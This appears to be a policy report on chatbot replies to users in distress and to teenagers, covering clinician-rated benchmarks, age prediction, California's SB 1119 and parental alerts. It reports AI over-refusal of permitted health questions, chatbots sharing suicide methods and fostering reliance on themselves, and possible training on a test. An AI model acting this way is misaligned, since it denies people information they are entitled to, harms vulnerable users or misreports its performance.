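| Hold a supportive conversation | Judged or blamed the user, or validated too much | 0.4% each |
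| Keep to the limits of an AI | Diagnosed a mental health condition | 10.0% |

The chatbots nearly always detected that something was wrong but often failed to ask about it, even though asking is among the safest things a chatbot can do. Developers who work only on risk detection would be improving the part that already succeeded in these conversations. In 3.7% of ratings, clinicians also found that a chatbot had shared information about possible suicide methods.

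The clinicians agreed fairly well, at 0.77 on a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement. An AI judge using the same form reached 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the two extremes, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four AI judges also missed some dangerous behaviour, each catching between 82 and 90 of the 106 ratings in which the clinicians' majority saw potential for serious harm.

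The clinicians and researchers all worked for Spring Health, a mental health company in which the researchers held shares. The clinicians had trained together on the form, so outside clinicians might agree less. The simulated users were all adults, and they did not always follow their instructions. Clinicians' ratings of how openly users disclosed their thoughts matched the researchers' instructions only 36.5% of the time. The test may therefore include too few of the vague, guarded conversations in which danger is hardest to detect.

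### Where calibration can fail

A calibrated reply depends on the model's judgement, which can be wrong, and better instructions may not solve this. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested instructions such as telling a model to be useful while avoiding harm. They changed how readily models refused in general more than how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. PsychoSafe's instructions show much the same pattern, adding nearly as many mistakes as correct refusals. Clinicians' instructions improved replies in Goel and colleagues' tests, but replying well to someone in distress is a different skill from recognising who is in danger.

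The best protection is a reply that depends as little as possible on guessing correctly. The advice to the worried friend is still safe if the student is the one at risk, and a direct question lets a person correct the model's mistake. This approach works less well when someone hides their intentions and asks for something ambiguous. In one Model Spec example, a user who has lost their job asks where to buy an everyday object, and the model is supposed to respond to the possible danger instead of answering the question. Some people who ask for innocent reasons will find that reply baffling, but a model that always answers such questions will sometimes help a person at risk get the means to harm themselves.

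Warmth creates a different danger, because a chatbot that always listens and never ends the conversation may become easier to talk to than anyone else. OpenAI's rules prohibit any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human company. In one example, a user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand them. In the good reply, the chatbot accepts that a short break can be fine and suggests explaining their feelings to the friends. In the bad reply, it agrees that people let you down and encourages the user to focus on the chatbot instead. VERA-MH also classifies encouraging people to rely on AI instead of human help as potentially very harmful. But reliance can develop over months, and a test that stops after 20 turns can't detect that. Barmina and colleagues add that supportive refusals might lead people to think a chatbot has emotional or therapeutic skills it lacks.

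The hardest objection to answer is that a good score may not mean fewer deaths. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on OpenAI's mental health results, argues that the scores do not show whether the behaviour OpenAI wants is right, or how much better it is than the alternative. One score rose from 27% to 92%, which, according to the commentary, may be a sign of training on the test. Barmina and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence of users' safety, and Bentley and colleagues do not yet know whether VERA-MH's scores predict what happens to real people.

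Rubrics are more convincing as evidence of failure than of success. A chatbot that never asks a suicidal person whether they are safe omits a question that clinicians consider basic and that research has not found to be harmful. A developer can correct that now, without waiting for a study that measures deaths. However, a higher score on the same rubric would not show whether the corrected chatbot saves anyone.

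## Should teenagers get different answers from adults?

A 16-year-old girl whose condom split last night has the same five days to take emergency contraception as a 30-year-old woman. Her age doesn't change the medical facts, though it may change how a chatbot should explain them and what else it should ask her. Yet companies and legislators often restrict "sensitive" or "sexual" content for minors as a single category, which can include romantic role-play, details of suicide methods and ordinary health education.

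### Role-play, methods and health education

The case for barring sexual and romantic role-play with minors is strong. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports of chatbots that posed as adults, pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to hide it. The letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on chatbots and children. These are parents' accounts rather than findings, but barring this kind of role-play takes nothing educational away from minors.

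A chatbot should withhold details of suicide methods from everyone, so a user's age adds little to that decision.

Restrictions on flirtation and methods of self-harm are not a reason to limit health education. An explanation of emergency contraception, for example, contains neither. Trials of school sex education found no sign that lessons led pupils to start having sex earlier, which is evidence against the remaining objection that such an explanation might encourage sex.

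OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers other developers separate classifier policies for graphic sexual content and for romantic or violent role-play. It warns that poorly defined rules can lead to "overly broad filtering".

Some requests are harder to classify. A girl might ask a chatbot to play her boyfriend so that she can practise telling him she doesn't want sex. A filter for romantic role-play would probably block this, although the practice could protect her. The chatbot could still suggest what to say and comment on her attempts without playing the boyfriend.

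Chatbots should sometimes ask young teenagers questions they wouldn't ask adults. If a thirteen-year-old asks about emergency contraception, the chatbot should tell her the same time limits for taking it that it would tell an adult. It should then gently ask how old the other person is and whether she felt pressured, because sex at that age may be abuse. Most adults would find those questions intrusive. The chatbot can also suggest an adult she could confide in, as long as it gives her the facts first, whether or not she agrees to talk to someone.

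### What companies do

OpenAI's first plans for teenagers were blunter than its current rules. In 2025 it announced that it would train ChatGPT not to flirt with users under 18 and not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in creative writing. Taken literally, the second rule would stop ChatGPT from telling a teenager how to help a suicidal friend.

The under-18 principles that the company added to its Model Spec that December call for extra care instead. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes replies with stronger guardrails, safer alternatives and encouragement to find support offline. The model should also avoid condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket refusal. But another principle puts safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and a cautious developer could use that to justify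 a blanket refusal.

The table compares these principles with ChatGPT's other measures for teenagers and with the rule at Character.AI, the app whose invented characters led to several lawsuits.

| Measure | Sex | Abuse | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's principles for under-18s | No romantic or sexual role-play, and extra care with explicit content | Extra care if a teenager asks to keep unsafe behaviour secret | Extra care, and crisis services if danger is imminent |
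| ChatGPT's sensitive-content setting | More caution about sexual role-play | Not listed | Not listed |
| ChatGPT's parental alerts | Not listed | Not listed | A linked parent may get an alert |
| Character.AI's ban on under-18s | No chat | No chat | No chat |

OpenAI's lists don't require ChatGPT to refuse questions about contraception, puberty or abuse. However, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the setting also covers "other sensitive or age-inappropriate content", which could include a very wide range of topics. A boy who asks how HIV spreads between men might get a full answer or a vague one, depending on how OpenAI trained the model to interpret that phrase. The setting is on by default, and a linked parent may be able to switch it off, but the teenager can't.

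OpenAI has started to publish tests of how its models handle difficult cases involving under-18s, including self-harm and sexual content. These tests would not detect over-refusal unless they also included ordinary health questions.

Character.AI's ban removes the romantic characters and probably takes away little health education, since a fantasy character is a poor source of it. Other companies' rules could do more damage. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that in 2025 Meta promised to train its chatbots to avoid conversations with minors that include sexual flirtation or describe self-harm. A teenager who admits to cutting is describing self-harm, so a clumsy version of this rule would turn away the people who most need a reply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Snap blocked drug-related keywords and that xAI's Kids Mode filters "mature topics".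 A keyword block could stop a teenager from asking what to do when a friend has overdosed.

### When the system guesses wrong

Giving teenagers different answers requires knowing which users are teenagers. OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It can override the date of birth the person gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate.

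In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 users are under 18. The system correctly identifies 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It therefore moves 900 teenagers and 450 adults into the teenage version and leaves 100 teenagers in the adult one. A third of the people in the teenage version would be adults, even though the system judged 95% of adults correctly.

In December 2025 OpenAI chose to give people the teenage version when it was unsure of their age, which protects more teenagers but also treats more adults as teenagers.

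Those adults lose sexual, romantic and violent role-play, and control over the sensitive-content setting. They may also get more guarded replies about subjects such as dieting. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares adult and teenage accounts, adds that adults in the United States can connect Apple Health data and some medical records.

To get the adult version back, a person has to send a selfie, an identity document or both to the company Persona, which deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image. Many people will find that acceptable, but survivors of sexual violence, who value anonymity highly, may not. An adult survivor who refuses will stay in the teenage version.

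If the teenage and adult versions give the same health information, a wrong guess about age does not matter for these questions. An adult mistaken for a teenager would lose some role-play, and a teenager mistaken for an adult would still learn about the 72-hour limit for starting medicine to prevent HIV. Each mistake does more harm when a company restricts more health education by age.

### What the law requires

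Laws on chatbots and minors are new and changing fast. The table shows the main ones.

| Law | Status | Crisis protocol | Content it restricts | Health information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Required for users of all ages | For minors, sexually explicit images and telling them to engage in explicit conduct | No exemption |
| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026, with most duties from July 2027 | Required for minors | Romantic interest, obscene matter, encouraging self-harm, diagnosis and treatment | Allows information on abuse and other unsafe circumstances, but doesn't mention sexual health |
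| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Required for users of all ages | None specifically for minors | No exemption |
| UK Online Safety Act | Child-protection duties in force since July 2025 | Not required | Pornography, and content that encourages or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | No general exemption, but the definitions leave out ordinary health education |
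| Australia's online safety codes | Covering AI companions since March 2026 | Rely mainly on limiting access | Sexually explicit material, and material promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Classification law considers whether material is medical or scientific |

None of these laws requires a chatbot to refuse a teenager's question about contraception or about helping a suicidal friend, but some give companies a reason to refuse.

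SB 243 exempts video game characters from its rules on companion chatbots, but only if they cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley. A games company can therefore avoid the law's duties by making its characters refuse those subjects. That may be reasonable for a game character, but a child who confides in one about self-harm will get no help from it.

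California's newer law, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. GovBuddy, a legislative tracking service, gives the full text in *SB 1119* (2026). The ban on obscene matter should not affect health education, because California's definition of obscenity requires, among other things, that the material lack serious scientific value. The ban on trying to "diagnose or treat" a child is more troublesome. Explaining that emergency contraception works for up to five days after sex is neither diagnosis nor treatment, but advising a particular girl to take it today comes closer, and a company's lawyers may prefer a referral.

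SB 1119 sets penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm. The law has no specific penalty for refusing to answer a safe question. Adding a sentence that permits age-appropriate information on sexual health, like the law's existing sentence on abuse, would reduce the incentive to refuse.

Other parts of SB 1119 could interrupt a conversation that is going well. A child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the limits. There is no exception for a child in crisis. The law also turns off memory of earlier conversations by default, but companies can still use information needed to keep the child safe, so they can keep notes about earlier signs of danger.

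The two California laws also appear to leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's specific rules for minors. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. Most of the new rules for children start six months later. The general requirement for a crisis protocol remains in force throughout.

New York may go further. By July 2026, its legislature had passed another chatbot bill, S.9051, which needs the governor's signature to become law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that S.9051 builds on AB 1064, a California bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or sexual interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025 because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. His concern was reasonable, because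 almost any chatbot is capable of a bad reply.

In 2025, U.S. senators proposed an outright ban on chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025). By the end of August 2026, there was still no such federal law. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, gave "the absence of federal action" as a reason for California to act.

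The British Act applies mainly to search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another. A chatbot that talks to one person, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography may fall outside it. The government said in early 2026 that it would extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots. Those rules cover encouraging suicide, which is already a crime, and would not restrict a plain answer about warning signs.

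### When a parent gets an alert

A parent who learns that a child may be about to attempt suicide can sit with the child, lock away anything dangerous and drive to a hospital, none of which a chatbot can do. Without an alert, some parents would have no idea that anything was wrong. If the danger is real and the home is safe, an alert could save a life.

An alert can also do harm. Girls told researchers that they would avoid clinics if their parents were going to find out, and teenagers who fear an alert may likewise hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot. If a parent is abusing the child, the alert may go to the abuser. An alert could also lead parents to ask why their daughter is suicidal and find out that she has a girlfriend.

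How harmful parental alerts are depends on what triggers them. An earlier draft of SB 1119 would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of "covered harm", which included physical harm and severe emotional harm. Under that draft, a cautious company might have told a parent about a pregnancy scare. In the final law, the alert provision applies only to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm.

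In that situation the company must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child, and it cannot choose this option if doing so risks serious harm to the child. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the law's text allows them to offer the crisis line instead, an alternative that is essential for a child who is afraid of a parent.

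If a company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. This clause doesn't repeat the exception for a dangerous home, so the child has less protection. The company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Parents can't read chats through ChatGPT's parental controls, but SB 1119 preserves any right they have under California privacy law to request their child's data.

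Companies have also expanded alerts to parents. OpenAI added notifications about eating disorders in August 2026 and says it limits what the parent sees. Under its 2025 plan, the company would also contact the authorities if a suicidal teenager was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

A company will usually know that a teenager's home is unsafe only if the teenager has mentioned it. Before alerting a parent, it could ask the teenager whether it is safe for that parent to know. It could also let teenagers name an aunt or a school counsellor in advance, much as OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact. Some teenagers would claim to be unsafe to avoid an awkward conversation, but connecting them to a crisis line or another adult would still get them some help.

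### How doctors handle the same problem

Doctors have long had to decide what they can tell a teenager without involving a parent. The leading British case began when Victoria Gillick challenged government guidance that let doctors give contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against her in 1985. It held that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves, a standard doctors call Gillick competence.

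One of the judges, Lord Fraser, set out when a doctor may give contraceptive advice or treatment without telling the parents:

- The girl understands the advice.
- The doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents or to let the doctor tell them.
- She is likely to have sex with or without contraception.
- Her health is likely to suffer without it.
- Her best interests require it.

A chatbot can't reliably assess most of the Gillick criteria from a few messages, which may not even reveal that the user is a fourteen-year-old girl. The Gillick test is therefore a poor basis for letting a chatbot do anything that resembles treatment.

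But explaining how emergency contraception works requires much less assessment of the person than prescribing it does. Schools and clinics give the same facts to whole classes and waiting rooms without testing each reader's maturity. A girl who learns about the five-day limit from a chatbot still has to see a pharmacist or a doctor, who can assess her understanding and notice signs of abuse. If the chatbot refuses to answer, she may never reach someone qualified to make that assessment.

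Medical confidentiality also has limits. In the United States, clinicians generally have to report suspected child abuse, and they can tell others if a patient is in serious danger. GR LGBTQ Healthcare Consortium's *Starting the Conversation about sexual health* advises clinicians to begin by explaining what they will keep private and what they may have to share, and to offer the teenager time alone. The teenager then knows these limits before deciding what to say.

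SB 1119 similarly requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified, but it doesn't specify when they must do so. A notice that a fifteen-year-old clicked past months earlier won't help her much. A chatbot could follow the clinicians more closely by repeating the warning when a conversation turns to self-harm and adding, if this is true, that questions about contraception don't trigger an alert.

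### What professional, parents' and youth groups want

The American Psychological Association favours more protection for younger users. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said in a statement published by OpenAI that young people's use of AI should be "thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults". The American Academy of Pediatrics supports confidential care for adolescents, with exceptions for serious danger. The two positions are compatible if supervision means knowing that a child uses a chatbot and talking with them about it, but not if it means reading every question.

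Parents' groups have mostly campaigned against chatbots that imitate friends and lovers. Mothers Against Media Addiction supported SB 1119. Parent Collective wanted the bill to adopt parts of New York's S.9051, and a California teachers' union asked for a ban on simulated affection and friendship. The committee's account of their positions includes no demand to keep facts about contraception or suicide prevention from teenagers.

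Groups that speak for young people disagree about restrictions. Encode, which began as a youth-led organisation, wanted a stronger SB 1119. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a different Californian law that restricts social media for under-16s, because it would cut them off from "essential information and experiences". Health educators make the most direct case for access. Healthy Teen Network's *Sexuality Education* (2017) calls for comprehensive sex education for all young people "with unfettered access", and training slides in ARSHEP's *Adolescent Friendly Health Services* (2026) describe accurate, unbiased health information as a right.
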